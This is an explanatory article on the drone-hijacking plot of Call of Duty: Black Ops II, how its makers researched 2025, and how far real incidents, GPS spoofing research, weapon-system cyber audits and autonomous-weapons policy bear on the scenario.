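# Call of Duty: Black Ops II and its 2025 scenario of a hijacked drone fleet

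## The game, its story and how its makers researched 2025

*Call of Duty: Black Ops II* is a first-person shooter, a video game played through the eyes of an armed character. The American studio Treyarch developed it, and Activision published it on 13 November 2012 as the ninth main game in the Call of Duty series. It grossed more than $500 million in its first 24 hours, then the largest launch of any entertainment product, and sold over 24 million copies within a year. Treyarch's earlier games had mostly drawn on past wars, but this one is set partly in what was then the future. Some missions take place between 1986 and 1989, in the proxy wars of the late Cold War, and others in 2025, when a terrorist named Raul Menendez seizes the US military's drones.

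The player spends most of the game as either Alex Mason, a CIA operative in the 1980s, or his son David, a Navy SEAL in 2025 with the codename Section. Menendez is the enemy of both men.

### Drones, remote control and autonomy

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, in the air or on the ground. Some drones have a distant pilot who controls every movement from a console, watching video from the aircraft's camera and sending commands over a radio or satellite link. Others steer themselves, using software to stay steady and follow a route. Most real drones combine the two. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone can therefore fly itself while a person still decides whether it fires.

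Each machine in the game can run by itself or take commands from a remote operator, as USNI Blog's *Call Of Duty* points out. The most prominent is the Dragonfire, a small armed quadcopter (a helicopter with four rotors). The player can send a group of Dragonfires to attack an enemy autonomously, or fly one directly. The CLAW is a four-legged walking robot with a machine gun on its back.

### From a warehouse fire to a hijacked fleet

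The fullest written accounts of the story are the fan-maintained articles on the Call of Duty Wiki. Menendez's grievance begins in Nicaragua, where his family loses its home in the 1972 earthquake. A year later his sister Josefina suffers terrible burns in a warehouse fire that the building's American owner set to collect $11,000 in insurance money. Menendez and his father grow rich in the drug trade, and the CIA kills the father. During a raid on the Menendez compound in the late 1980s, Alex Mason's comrade Frank Woods throws a grenade that kills Josefina. Menendez fakes his death and takes revenge in Panama in 1989. He tricks Woods into shooting Alex Mason, cripples Woods, and leaves him and the young David alive with a promise to return.

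In 2014 Menendez returns under the name Odysseus and founds Cordis Die, an online mass movement that rails against the richest one per cent. By 2025 it has about two billion followers, most of whom do not know that their leader made his fortune from guns and drugs.

In 2018 Menendez attacks China's stock exchanges with a computer worm and lets the United States take the blame. China responds by banning exports of rare earths, 17 metals used in electronics, motors and weapons. A second Cold War follows between NATO and the Strategic Defense Coalition (SDC), a bloc led by China. Menendez secretly helps the SDC's chairman, Tian Zhao, hoping to push the two sides into open war.

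His weapon depends on celerium, a fictional rare-earth element. An engineer named Chloe Lynch develops it for one of his companies, and another employee shrinks the result to a chip. In the Call of Duty Wiki's general article on the game, celerium is a quantum computer that can break into any system, but elsewhere on the site it is the element. The two descriptions are consistent if the computer is made from the element.

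David Mason's team learns of the planned cyberattack in Myanmar in April 2025, follows the trail through Pakistan and the Cayman Islands, and captures Menendez on the Yemeni island of Socotra on 19 June. Menendez has arranged his own capture. His captors bring him aboard the USS Barack Obama, a fictional aircraft carrier from which he can reach the American command network. According to the Call of Duty Wiki's chronicle of the war, his forces then attack the ship, and Javier Salazar, a member of Mason's team who has been working for Menendez, frees him. The ship's commander, Admiral Briggs, reboots its computers to fight off the attack, but the reboot disables the security that would have kept Menendez out. Salazar shoots the guards on the bridge. Menendez takes out his false right eye, where he has hidden the celerium chip, and uploads the virus.

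Although the plot involves hacking, Menendez carries the virus onto the ship in person and relies on a traitor to get it to the right computer. He attacks the command network that controls all the drones, so he does not have to break into them one at a time.

He sends the drones first to Los Angeles, where the leaders of the G20 countries are meeting. He hopes that killing them will also wreck the world economy. Mason gets the American president out of the city, partly on foot and partly by flying a borrowed fighter jet. American forces then trace the drones' command signal to a base in Haiti and storm it.

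### Whose drones they are, and what becomes of them

Fans' summaries conflict on whose drones Menendez takes. The Call of Duty Wiki's biography of him describes a plan to hack the drones of both the United States and China and turn them on their own countries' cities. Accounts of what he actually does have him take only US drones. He seizes the entire US fleet in the chronicle of the war, the general article and the game's own description of the last mission, which the Wiki quotes. Treyarch told journalists the same thing before release. After a studio briefing, Giant Bomb described a villain who takes the whole American fleet and turns it against both the United States and China.

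The hijacked fleet is almost certainly American, though its targets lie in both the United States and China. If the player has won China over as an ally, China's coalition, the SDC, sends hundreds of drones to defend the Obama after Menendez has uploaded the virus, according to the game's own mission summaries, which Gamepressure's *Mission 09* reproduces. The SDC could hardly send drones that Menendez had already taken. Where the alliance has failed, according to Gamepressure's *Mission 11*, an American cabinet secretary tells the president that China's situation is as bad as that of the United States. American drones over Chinese cities would explain that remark just as well as hijacked Chinese drones would.

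Most of those targets survive. In Haiti, Mason reaches the control room but fails to regain command of the drones. Menendez broadcasts live pictures of the drones over New York, Shanghai and Washington (one of the Wiki's articles mentions only New York), and then every drone destroys itself. The player fights through the bombardment of only one city, Los Angeles.

In the same broadcast, Menendez explains that the drones' self-destruction has crippled the US military, and he calls on Cordis Die to rise against a government that can no longer defend itself. The hijack is thus a way to disarm a country that has come to depend on its machines. Mark Lamia, the head of Treyarch, told GameWatcher (2012) that this idea came from the studio's outside adviser, who had given the writers the "flipside" of progress in robotics, which was dependence on it.

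### What the player can change

The player cannot prevent the hijack, because Menendez reaches the bridge and uploads the virus on every path. The player's decisions do affect who survives and how the great powers align.

The line-up depends on the Strike Force missions, optional battles in which the player directs soldiers and drones from above or takes control of any one of them. If the player loses one, the story continues with the loss, whereas losing elsewhere in the game returns the player to the last saved point. A player who wins them all, and kills Zhao in the process, brings the United States and China together and ends the second Cold War. To save the Obama, the player must also wound Admiral Briggs or leave him alone, rather than kill him, while controlling Menendez in the scene on the bridge.

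At the end, Mason has Menendez at gunpoint. If Mason shoots, a prepared video appears on YouTube, the followers of Cordis Die riot and the White House burns. Later games in the series treat this ending as what happened. If Mason takes him prisoner, the outcome depends on whether Chloe Lynch is alive. If she is, she stops a celerium worm that is attacking power grids, and Menendez stays in his cell. Otherwise, the worm lets him escape, and he murders Woods, digs up his sister's body and sets himself on fire.

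To reach the ending that fans rate as the best, the player has to shoot Mason's partner, an American named Harper. Earlier in the story, the player controls Farid, a CIA agent inside Cordis Die, and Menendez orders him to shoot Harper, who has been captured. Farid survives only if he obeys, and he later takes the bullet meant for Lynch.

### Singer's list

Treyarch's several advisers included Oliver North, a retired Marine officer and central figure in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. He told the team about false passports and secret cash deliveries, according to GamesBeat's *Treyarch unveils Call of Duty*. The studio consulted Peter W. Singer about the game's future setting. Singer, a political scientist, directed a programme on 21st-century defence at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and had published *Wired for War*, a book about military robots, in 2009.

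Singer thought Treyarch at first wanted only his advice on gadgets, but the work turned out to be broader, he told Yannick LeJacq in The Wall Street Journal's *Secrets of Call of Duty* (2012). It began with discussions of what the world would look like in 2025, which conflicts would matter and who would take part in them. From there the team developed the settings, missions and characters.

Singer also drew up a master list of weapons technology in three groups: technologies that armed forces were already using but few people had noticed, prototypes, and technologies that existed only as research programmes and were likely but not certain to arrive. He excluded pure invention. To explain the difference, he contrasted the Manhattan Project, a real programme to build an unproven weapon, with a substance he made up on the spot and gave a nonsense name. The drones, the rivalry and the trade dispute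 all came out of research, but celerium, the element that lets Menendez combine them into a catastrophe, is made up and does not meet Singer's standard.

The Dragonfire quadrotor shows the method working as Singer intended. When Venables (2012) asked him in *Peter Singer*, an interview for Forbes, how feasible it was, Singer explained where the idea had come from. The military was then concentrating on aircraft such as the Predator, which is about as big as a Cessna. He and the team looked at the opposite trend, towards smaller machines like the Raven, which a soldier launches by throwing it, and the Switchblade, which he compared to a rolled-up magazine. Hobbyists could already buy a quadcopter for around $300. The remaining steps were to imagine a weapon on it and to make it simple enough for an untrained person to fly. Every part existed in 2012, and Treyarch built a working version for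 an advertisement.

Singer's account of the hijack was more abstract. Michael Peck interviewed him for *Foreign Policy* in May 2012 under the title "Since When Does Brookings Make Video Games?", and Feral Jundi's *Peter Singer Interview About ‘Call Of Duty’ And The Future Of Warfare* (2012) reproduces the interview in full. Singer spoke of "battle-zone persuasion". Nobody could redirect a spear after it was thrown, but an enemy can in principle give new instructions to a weapon that runs on software. The term is loose, since Singer used it for jamming a machine as well as taking it over, and only a takeover would serve Menendez's plan. Singer also told Venables that real interference with drones had been a source of ideas, including insurgents in Iraq who had watched the video feeds of American aircraft.

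### Why China, and why rare earths

Singer steered the writers towards tension between the United States and China, which he thought might grow into something like a new Cold War. He told LeJacq that this work came some eighteen months before the Pentagon's "pivot" to the Pacific, but the gap was probably shorter. Dave Anthony, the game's director, said in Destructoid's *How Treyarch created a realistic premise in Black Ops II* that work on the conflict had begun a year before March 2012, in the spring of 2011. The Obama administration announced the pivot in November 2011.

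Singer had in mind a plot like those of the James Bond films rather than a straight war between the two countries. Bond seldom simply fights the Soviets, and a third party such as Goldfinger or the organisation Spectre is usually trying to start the war. Menendez has that role in 2025. His presence also softens the story's portrayal of China, because an independent villain takes most of the blame for the hostility, as Live Science's *New Game's Fictional Drone Inspires US Military* noted before the game came out.

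The team still needed a reason for the two powers to quarrel. Singer told them that everybody would be fighting over rare earths, and Anthony drew a comparison with oil. By his figures, Iran caused trouble with control of only about a tenth of the world's oil, while China controlled over 95% of rare earths, which drones and robots require. In March 2012 Anthony watched President Obama announce on live television a World Trade Organization complaint against China over rare earths, and was astonished to see real events starting to match the script.

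Rare earths were a good choice of issue, though a less prophetic one than Anthony's story suggests. With a quick search in 2012, Giant Bomb's reporter found headlines about China's control of rare earths and predictions of a new Cold War over it. The game's writers took a worry that specialists already shared and set it in 2025.

The comparison with oil also has weak points. Most rare earths are fairly common in the earth's crust, although Singer told Venables that they are "really, really rare". China controls the supply through mining and refining, which other countries can rebuild if they are willing to spend the money and wait. Unlike oil, which is used up when burned, the magnet in a drone's motor lasts for years, so an export ban would severely limit the production of new drones but leave the existing fleet flying.

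### "Plausibly authentic"

Anthony wanted the future to "feel real". He wanted *Black Ops II* to look like an extension of the present, unlike *Star Wars*, which he considered too shiny and too far away. He presented Singer's involvement as the guarantee of this, but made him sound rather more official than he was. Anthony said that Brookings was "essentially" a think tank for the US government, and that Singer was the person the government went to when it wanted to know the future. Brookings is a private institute, and Singer advised the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, as did many others.

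Lamia had a more modest aim, telling LeJacq that Treyarch needed an awesome game that felt "plausibly authentic" rather than a perfectly realistic one. The research was there to inspire the designers, who were free to depart from it. He thought people could predict the next five years pretty accurately, but that experts all said different things about what would happen beyond ten, and he welcomed the freedom that gave the studio.

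The designers looked back thirteen years before extrapolating thirteen years forward. They found that the consoles the game would run on had as much computing power as the mainframes that once ran military infrastructure. They concluded that guns would hardly change by 2025 but that the electronics mounted on them would change a great deal. Airports already had scanners that could see through clothing, and the military had mapping equipment that filled the top of a large vehicle. In the game, this technology has shrunk to fit in a rifle sight that shows enemies behind cover. Lamia said that whether anyone ever built such a sight was "irrelevant" and played no part in the decision to include it.

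Treyarch's research sometimes conflicted with what felt realistic, and the studio then chose what felt realistic. Lamia gave examples in *Call of Duty*, an interview with Watts for the site Shacknews. The team debated whether energy weapons would be common by 2025, and it reworked a sniper rifle several times because the gun seemed too much like science fiction. The first design for the CLAW was leaner and more like an animal. Lamia granted that real robots might well develop that way, but the studio chose another shape because it "felt more grounded". Treyarch tested whether a player in 2012 would believe in a machine, which is different from whether the machine was likely to exist.

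The studio emphasized its research when presenting the game to the press. It spent 82 minutes explaining the premise to journalists, with clips from CNN, and gave them a book to study at home, according to PC Gamer's *Black Ops 2 preview*.

Singer was more cautious about what the research could support. When Peck asked him whether the game was plausible, he said the political and technological trends were, and called them the key drivers of the future. But he said anyone who used the game as a crystal ball would probably be disappointed. He gave Jules Verne as a parallel, since the world did get submarines but never got Captain Nemo. He told Live Science that the game was "not a predictor", because the same trends could lead to any number of futures.

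After Treyarch's presentation, GamesBeat's reporter believed that a terrorist could quite plausibly take over a whole fleet of robots with a cyberattack. Singer's claims in these interviews were more limited. He expected armed forces to own many more robots and their enemies to try to turn those robots against them, and he wanted people to start building defences.

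## Whether a drone fleet could be hijacked

Hijacking a drone means taking command of it from its owner and using it. Jamming its radio, crashing it or spying through its camera is easier, and most incidents described as drone hijackings were one of these. To hijack a whole fleet, Menendez has to have inside help, find a way into the system that sends the drones their orders, defeat its encryption and its checks on who is giving the orders, reach every drone at once, and keep control long enough to attack. Attackers and testers have managed parts of this separately, but no publicly known attacker has combined them against a military fleet.

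### Turning a weapon instead of destroying it

Singer was writing about this kind of attack well before he worked on the game. In *Why Hollywood Security Is Better Than The Pentagon's*, published in December 2009, Singer (2009) predicted "battles of persuasion", which would include altering the information that an enemy's machines rely on. If someone told Tom Cruise's character in *Top Gun* to treat every American F-14 as an enemy MiG, Singer argued, he would laugh and ignore the instruction, but a robotic pilot would follow it and treat its own side as targets. Singer repeated the idea and the example in his 2012 interviews, where he called it "battle-zone persuasion".

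He also gave two real cases in the interview that Feral Jundi reproduces: Stuxnet, and an earlier raid in which Israel "turned off" Syria's air defences before bombing a nuclear site. Israeli aircraft did bomb a reactor building in Syria in September 2007, and the air defences did not stop them. Neither government has explained why, and published accounts range from ordinary jamming to an intrusion into the defence network. Even in Singer's version, this was not a hijack, because the defences were only disabled and did not fire on Syrian aircraft.

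Stuxnet is a better example, because its makers used Iran's equipment for their own purpose. This malicious software reached the controllers of the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the machines until many of them broke, while showing the operators normal readings. The plant had no internet connection, so someone probably carried the software in on a portable drive, much as Menendez carries his chip onto the ship. But Stuxnet's makers had to tailor it to a particular plant, and the sabotage was slow.

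### What attackers gained from real drones

American forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from U.S. drones. Gorman, Dreazen and Cole (2009), in *Insurgents hack U.S. drones*, reported that militants had been intercepting live video from Predator drones with software such as SkyGrabber, a $25.95 program designed for downloading films and music. The drones sent some of their video unencrypted to command posts and to patrols on the ground. According to Singer, the military had known of the problem since its operations in the Balkans but assumed that enemies in the Middle East would not discover it.

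The militants could see what the Americans were watching, which is useful to anyone in hiding, but they could not steer the aircraft. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* noted that officials had no evidence that anyone had compromised control of the drones. Singer compared the interception to listening in on police radio and told would-be scriptwriters that the danger fell short of a Hollywood blockbuster.

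In 2011 a virus infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which pilots fly Predators and Reapers over war zones. *Get Hacked, Don’t Tell* (Shachtman, 2011) reported that the virus recorded the pilots' keystrokes, and that the base had known about it for two weeks without telling the Air Force's network defenders, who read about it in the press. The Air Force disputed that the virus recorded keystrokes. It described the virus as a common program for stealing login details and said that control of the aircraft "was never in question", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force says drone computer virus poses ‘no threat’* (2011). Dark Reading reported that the infected machines supported drone operations but were separate from the ones that pilots flew with, and an official said that thieves used this type of software to collect passwords for gambling and gaming sites.

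If the Air Force was right, the attacker gained nothing of military use and may not have known where the virus had ended up. The incident is still relevant to the plot because malicious software reached a drone base, apparently without anyone aiming it there, and the people responsible for fighting it learned of it only after others had.

The loss of an RQ-170 Sentinel in December 2011 comes closest to a hijack, if Iran's account is true. The CIA was flying the RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an engineer whose name was withheld for his safety said that Iranian specialists had jammed the link between the drone and its operators, which put it on autopilot. He said they then sent it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran at what its navigation system calculated was its home base in Afghanistan. He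 attributed the damage to the drone's underside to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places.

The Pentagon agreed that the controllers had lost control, but a spokesman said there was no indication of hostile activity, according to ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011). Iran then displayed a largely intact aircraft, and American officials who blamed a malfunction could not explain how it had come down in such good condition. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted the engineer's story. The Texas researchers who later spoofed a drone of their own also doubted it, because a CIA aircraft should have been navigating by encrypted military GPS. But they mentioned a conjecture that would make the story possible. The drone might have been programmed to fall back on civilian GPS if it lost the military signals, in which case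 Iran could have jammed the military signals and faked the civilian ones.

The public evidence does not settle the matter. But even the engineer said his side had landed the drone without cracking its remote-control signals, so Iran could not have given it orders. Iran got one surveillance aircraft onto the ground, and USNI Blog goes much too far in claiming that Iran has hacked American drones "repeatedly with relative ease".

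### How GPS spoofing works

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. The US military encrypts the signals for its own use, but the civilian signals have a published format and contain nothing to prove that they came from a satellite. In July 2012, Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the civilian signals were like Monopoly money because they have a detailed design but no protection against forgery.

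GPS spoofing means sending false signals so that a receiver miscalculates its position. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe how their device did this to a drone. The device received the real satellite signals and produced copies, matched to the originals at the drone's antenna and at first too weak to have any effect. It then raised the power until the copies were slightly stronger than the originals, and the drone's receiver began to track them instead. The operator could then shift the calculated position by gradually shifting the copies. The receiver had a standard safeguard that discards any satellite signal that disagrees with the others, but it didn't help because the forged signals all agreed with one another.

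The team tried this on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. They used the university's own drone, an $80,000 miniature helicopter of a type used by police. While it hovered 50 or 60 feet up, a transmitter on a hilltop 620 metres away sent it false signals indicating a steady climb. The autopilot corrected for the climb, and the helicopter plunged. A safety pilot took over about ten feet from the ground.

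The autopilot was still following its owner's order to hover throughout. The researchers had changed only its calculated position, so they had to steer indirectly, by faking a movement in the opposite direction, which they managed for short periods. To fly the drone somewhere, an attacker would have to know its true position to within a metre or so at every moment, and predict how the autopilot would react and what path it was trying to follow. Shepard and colleagues concluded that crashing a drone this way is easy but fine control is difficult. Spoofing might also make a GPS-aimed weapon hit the wrong place, but it does not let the attacker order an attack.

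A trade body for drone makers, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, told the same House committee that real attacks would be much harder than the demonstration. The attacker would have to locate and track the drone, and the Texas team had needed four years to write its software. Since October 2006, the Pentagon had also required new drones to have receivers that authenticate encrypted military signals. The association had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, but Humphreys agreed that the average hacker could not build a device like the Texas team's. His team was more worried about specialists, and estimated that over 100 university researchers could build one with a year's work.

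Ten days after the test, Wright (2012) published *Texas College Professor Proves Black Ops 2 Drone-Hacking Scenario is Totally Plausible*, but the professor had demonstrated the hack on only one civilian helicopter. An attacker has to match this kind of spoofing to each target's position, so it is a poor way to capture a fleet scattered over several continents.

The test also came too late to have inspired the game's premise, although Singer told Venables that the makers had taken inspiration from a University of Texas team that hacked a drone's GPS. His interview with Peck, which describes the hijacking of America's robots, had appeared on 8 May. Singer may have been thinking of the team's earlier work. Its members had studied the security of civilian GPS for several years, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012),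 and their device was an advanced version of one described in January 2009. Humphreys had also warned of the havoc a spoofer could cause in a public talk in February 2012, as *GPS Hijacking Catches Feds, Drone Makers Off Guard* (2012) recalls. Or Singer may have mixed up the order of events. In the Venables interview, in November 2012, he said the RQ-170 had been lost "just a couple of months ago", when it had been eleven months.

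Cruder spoofing can affect a wide area and has become routine in the war in Ukraine. Both armies jam and spoof each other's drones on a huge scale, mostly to make them crash, miss or lose their way. Ukraine has sent some of Russia's long-range attack drones off course into Belarus or back towards Russia. Both sides have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio link to jam, and with software that lets a drone complete its attack after losing its link. Either side would benefit from controlling the other's drones, but neither has publicly shown that it can take over a fleet.

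### Getting into the command system

Menendez targets the network the United States uses to command its drones, rather than the satellite signals. The network is harder to enter, but entering it would let him give the drones orders.

Some weapon systems have been easy to break into. In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its findings on the cybersecurity of American weapons. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full access within a day, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2018). Testers used fairly simple tools and largely went unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Earlier tests had "routinely" found such weaknesses, and Pentagon officials had dismissed the results as unrealistic. One system kept out remote intruders but failed against "insiders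 and near-siders", according to AFCEA's *GAO*. Menendez has both kinds of access in the game, because he is on the bridge of the Obama and a traitor is helping him.

The GAO did not name the systems, so readers can't tell whether any of them was a drone. Controlling one weapon is also very different from controlling the network that commands thousands. The findings are eight years old, and the Pentagon has had time to fix those faults, but also to buy a great deal of new software that could have others.

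A well-protected command link has both encryption, which stops outsiders from reading a message, and authentication, which lets the receiver check who sent it. Militants could watch the Predators' video because it lacked encryption, and Humphreys could forge civilian GPS signals because they lack authentication. In the game, celerium defeats both protections. *Call of Duty and Our Geopolitical Reality* (Dulgarian, 2024) fairly calls it "MacGuffin technology", a device that exists because the plot needs it. Calling it a quantum computer does not make the hijacking more plausible, since a powerful quantum computer would threaten some kinds of encryption far more than others.

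Real intruders usually bypass encryption by stealing a password or key, exploiting a software flaw, or using a terminal already authorized on the network. Menendez might not have needed celerium, because if the ship's computers had the authority to command the drones, they would have encrypted and authenticated his orders.

### From one drone to a hundred

Suppose an enemy has a 1% chance of taking any particular drone in a fleet of 100. If the drones are independent, so that taking one doesn't make taking another more likely, the enemy will take one drone on average. The chance of taking all 100 is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

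Now suppose that all 100 drones share a flaw in their software or command system, and that the enemy has a 1% chance of finding and using it. The average loss is still one drone, because 1% of 100 is one, but the enemy now takes either the whole fleet or nothing, and the chance of losing the whole fleet is 1%. If the fleet is divided into ten groups of ten, each with different software and a separate flaw that the enemy has a 1% chance of exploiting, the risk of losing the whole fleet falls between the two cases.

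| Fleet of 100 drones | Average loss | Chance of losing none | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every drone independent | 1 | 37% | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| Ten groups with different software | 1 | 90% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One flaw shared by all | 1 | 99% | 1% |

The 1% figure is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for any small percentage. The fleet with the shared flaw will usually have the best record until the day it loses every drone, so a history without incidents is weak evidence that a fleet is safe.

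Scharre (2016), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He argued that a flaw in one such weapon would probably exist in every identical one, so armed forces should consider how much damage all of them could do together before anyone could stop them. People make mistakes too, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. They can also ignore an order that makes no sense, such as one to attack their own side. Scharre's worst case was "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on friendly forces because of an error or because an enemy has hacked them.

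The possible damage depends partly on how long a weapon can keep operating. Scharre compared several ways of attacking a radar station. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search for radars for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles might fly for 8 to 24 hours and attack repeatedly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot air-defence batteries hit friendly aircraft. The crews could then stop firing, but Scharre argued that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more.

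In one of Scharre's examples, a shared flaw caused failures with no enemy involved. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, a fault that testing had missed shut down all their onboard computers as the planes crossed the International Date Line. Testing will always miss some faults. By the figures Scharre cites, even very rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, which implies 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would be useless to an attacker.

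Defense One (2015) had already applied the argument to hacking. A cyberattack on an ordinary fighter might ground it, but one on an autonomous weapon could give the enemy control of it. Scharre's remedy was to have a person approve each engagement. That works well against malfunctions, but it could have stopped Menendez only if he could not reach the approval system from the network he had captured. Otherwise, he could have forged the approvals.

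Security flaws in commercial robots have since come closer to the game's plot than anything that has happened to a military drone. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several models of walking robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots shared the same built-in encryption keys, and an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of one. An infected robot could then infect others nearby by itself. In February 2026 a man who wanted to drive his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a games controller found that he could also access about 7,000 other people's vacuums, including their cameras. DJI's servers had confirmed that he was a customer without properly checking which machines were his.

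To hijack the whole American drone fleet at once, Menendez would need the Pentagon to have connected it all to one command system first. When Singer spoke to Peck in 2012, the fleet included about 7,000 aircraft and 12,000 ground vehicles, from Predators to robots that a soldier could carry. They came from different manufacturers and used different control equipment. A soldier controls a Raven drone from a few miles away, for example, and a virus on an aircraft carrier has no obvious way to reach it.

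### Keeping control

Once the owner notices the hijacking, he can cut the links, change the keys, ground the drones that have not taken off and shoot at those in the air. An attacker who has to keep transmitting also gives away his position, which is how the Americans in the game find the base in Haiti.

Autonomy removes much of this protection. If a hijacker can load new targets into drones that need no further orders, he needs to control the command system only briefly, and cutting the link afterwards won't stop the drones. The fibre-optic drones used in Ukraine are hard to hijack because a single operator controls each one through a cable. A fleet that gets its software from one central source and then fights autonomously would be far more vulnerable.

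Even then, the hijacker can use only the drones that have fuel, weapons and a target within range. In 2012 only some American drones were armed, and many were small enough to launch by hand. Menendez would have found very few of them within range of Los Angeles.

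## Autonomous weapons in the game and in policy

The machines in *Black Ops II* can select targets without human input, a difference from most military drones of 2012 that Robert Rath discussed in The Escapist that December. Of the real machines he mentioned, the closest to those in the game was the X-47B, a stealth drone the US Navy had started testing that year. It could take off from an aircraft carrier at the click of a mouse and fly a planned mission without a pilot, with a person monitoring it.

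### What the machines do by themselves

In the Los Angeles mission, the player's Dragonfire quadcopters fire on enemies from above without further orders and help clear waves of soldiers quickly, according to GamesBeat. Treyarch wrote new software for the enemy Dragonfires, Lamia told The Wall Street Journal, and friendly ones act as squadmates in some levels. The CLAW (Cognitive Land Assault Weapon) also appears on both sides. The player meets an enemy one in Los Angeles and has to shoot at the wheels in its legs.

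In the Strike Force missions, the player decides how much to leave to the machines. In a battle at a Singapore shipping terminal, for example, the player can command the whole force from above or directly control a CLAW or a Dragonfire and fire its weapons. Lamia saw little difference between playing as a soldier and playing as a drone, because either way "there's a target, and then you aim and you shoot at it". That is true when the player flies the drone, but a Dragonfire can also fly itself, without the player choosing its targets. The argument over autonomous weapons is mostly about who makes that choice.

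Rath found two missions that portray autonomy less favorably. In the flooded streets of Lahore, a hovering drone kills anyone its searchlights catch. At a floating resort in the Cayman Islands, Mason's team tries to stop a terrorist attack, and the security drones, which treat everyone with a weapon as an enemy, open fire on the team. According to Rath, this can happen without a malfunction or a hacker because the drones' rule is too crude to distinguish rescuers from attackers.

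### Who commands the hijacked fleet

Menendez's drones attack Los Angeles and the other cities he picks. At the end they destroy themselves because that suits his plan, which a machine with any interest in its own survival would hardly do. In a story of machine rebellion, such as *The Terminator*, the machines instead have aims of their own and people are in the way. Rath summed up the game's theme as the fear that our drones might "turn against us", a description that fits either kind of story.

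A machine rebellion and a hijacking need different remedies. Engineers who feared a rebellion would try to build machines that obey. Menendez's drones already obey perfectly, but they can't detect that he has no right to command them. Protecting against a hijacking means securing the software and the command system, and perhaps deciding in advance what no order should be able to make the drones do. The plot suits Singer's view of war, whose causes he told The Wall Street Journal were "human greed, human anger, human miscalculation, human arrogance", whether people fought with sticks or with Predator drones.

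### How autonomy affects the risk of hijacking

A remotely piloted drone depends on the link to its pilot. If an enemy jams the link, the pilot loses the video feed, and the drone does whatever its designers planned for that case, such as circling or flying home. An enemy who could forge commands might take over the drone, but the pilot would probably notice that it had stopped responding. An autonomous drone needs the link less, so an enemy has fewer chances to interfere with it in flight. Armed forces that expect jamming therefore have a good reason to want autonomy.

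The same independence helps a hijacker who has already changed the drone's software or targets, because there is no pilot to notice on the video that the drone is heading for Los Angeles, or to refuse to fire. The owner may still have supervisors who can stop an attack, but each might be responsible for dozens of drones, and a skilled intruder could send them false readings, as Stuxnet's makers did to the operators at Natanz.

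Menendez would also need about 1,000 trained pilots to attack with 1,000 remotely piloted drones at once. He needs none if the drones fly themselves and find their own targets in the cities he names, and a flaw shared by all of them would let him redirect them together. If the fleet were remotely piloted, he could perhaps have disarmed the United States by crashing or grounding many of the drones, but he could not have bombed its cities without pilots.

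### "Losing Humanity"

Six days after the game's release, the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2012) published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Two days later the Pentagon issued a policy on the same weapons. There is no evidence that the game influenced either document, and work on both must have begun well before it went on sale.

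*Losing Humanity* is mainly about civilians. In it, Human Rights Watch argued that machines lack the human qualities that restrain killing in war. These include the judgement the law requires to tell a fighter from a frightened bystander, and non-legal restraints such as compassion. The group also thought it would be very hard to hold anyone accountable when such a weapon killed unlawfully, which would weaken the law's power to deter future unlawful killings. Rath pointed out that one could argue equally well for blaming the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer. He thought a ban laudable but impractical, largely because autonomy is hard to define.

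This case would apply equally to a weapon that no outsider could hijack. The proposed ban would have made Menendez's plan much harder by removing the machines that one man can use in large numbers, but it would still have allowed remotely piloted drones, which an enemy might also try to capture.

### What the game leaves out

Because Menendez hijacks the drones, he is clearly to blame for the deaths in Los Angeles, and the game's writers do not have to address the question of legal responsibility. Responsibility would have been much harder to assign if the security drones in the Cayman Islands had shot a guest who was carrying a gun for protection. Civilians are also mostly out of sight in the attack on Los Angeles, where the player fights through an evacuated city centre.

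Rath compared *Black Ops II* with two other 2012 games that deal with what it omits. In *Spec Ops: The Line*, Captain Walker and his men are outnumbered by American soldiers who have gone rogue in Dubai. Walker orders an attack with white phosphorus, a chemical that causes severe burns, and the player picks the targets through a drone's camera, which shows people only as white shapes. Afterwards the squad walks through the wreckage and finds that it has also killed many civilians, including a woman still holding her dead daughter.

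The scene closely resembled current events. Rath cited a Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimate that American drones had killed between 2,597 and 3,398 people in Pakistan, including 473 to 889 civilians. The CIA sometimes attacked groups of unidentified people because their behaviour looked suspicious from the air. Operators had full control of their aircraft when they caused these deaths, so better protection against hackers would not have prevented them.

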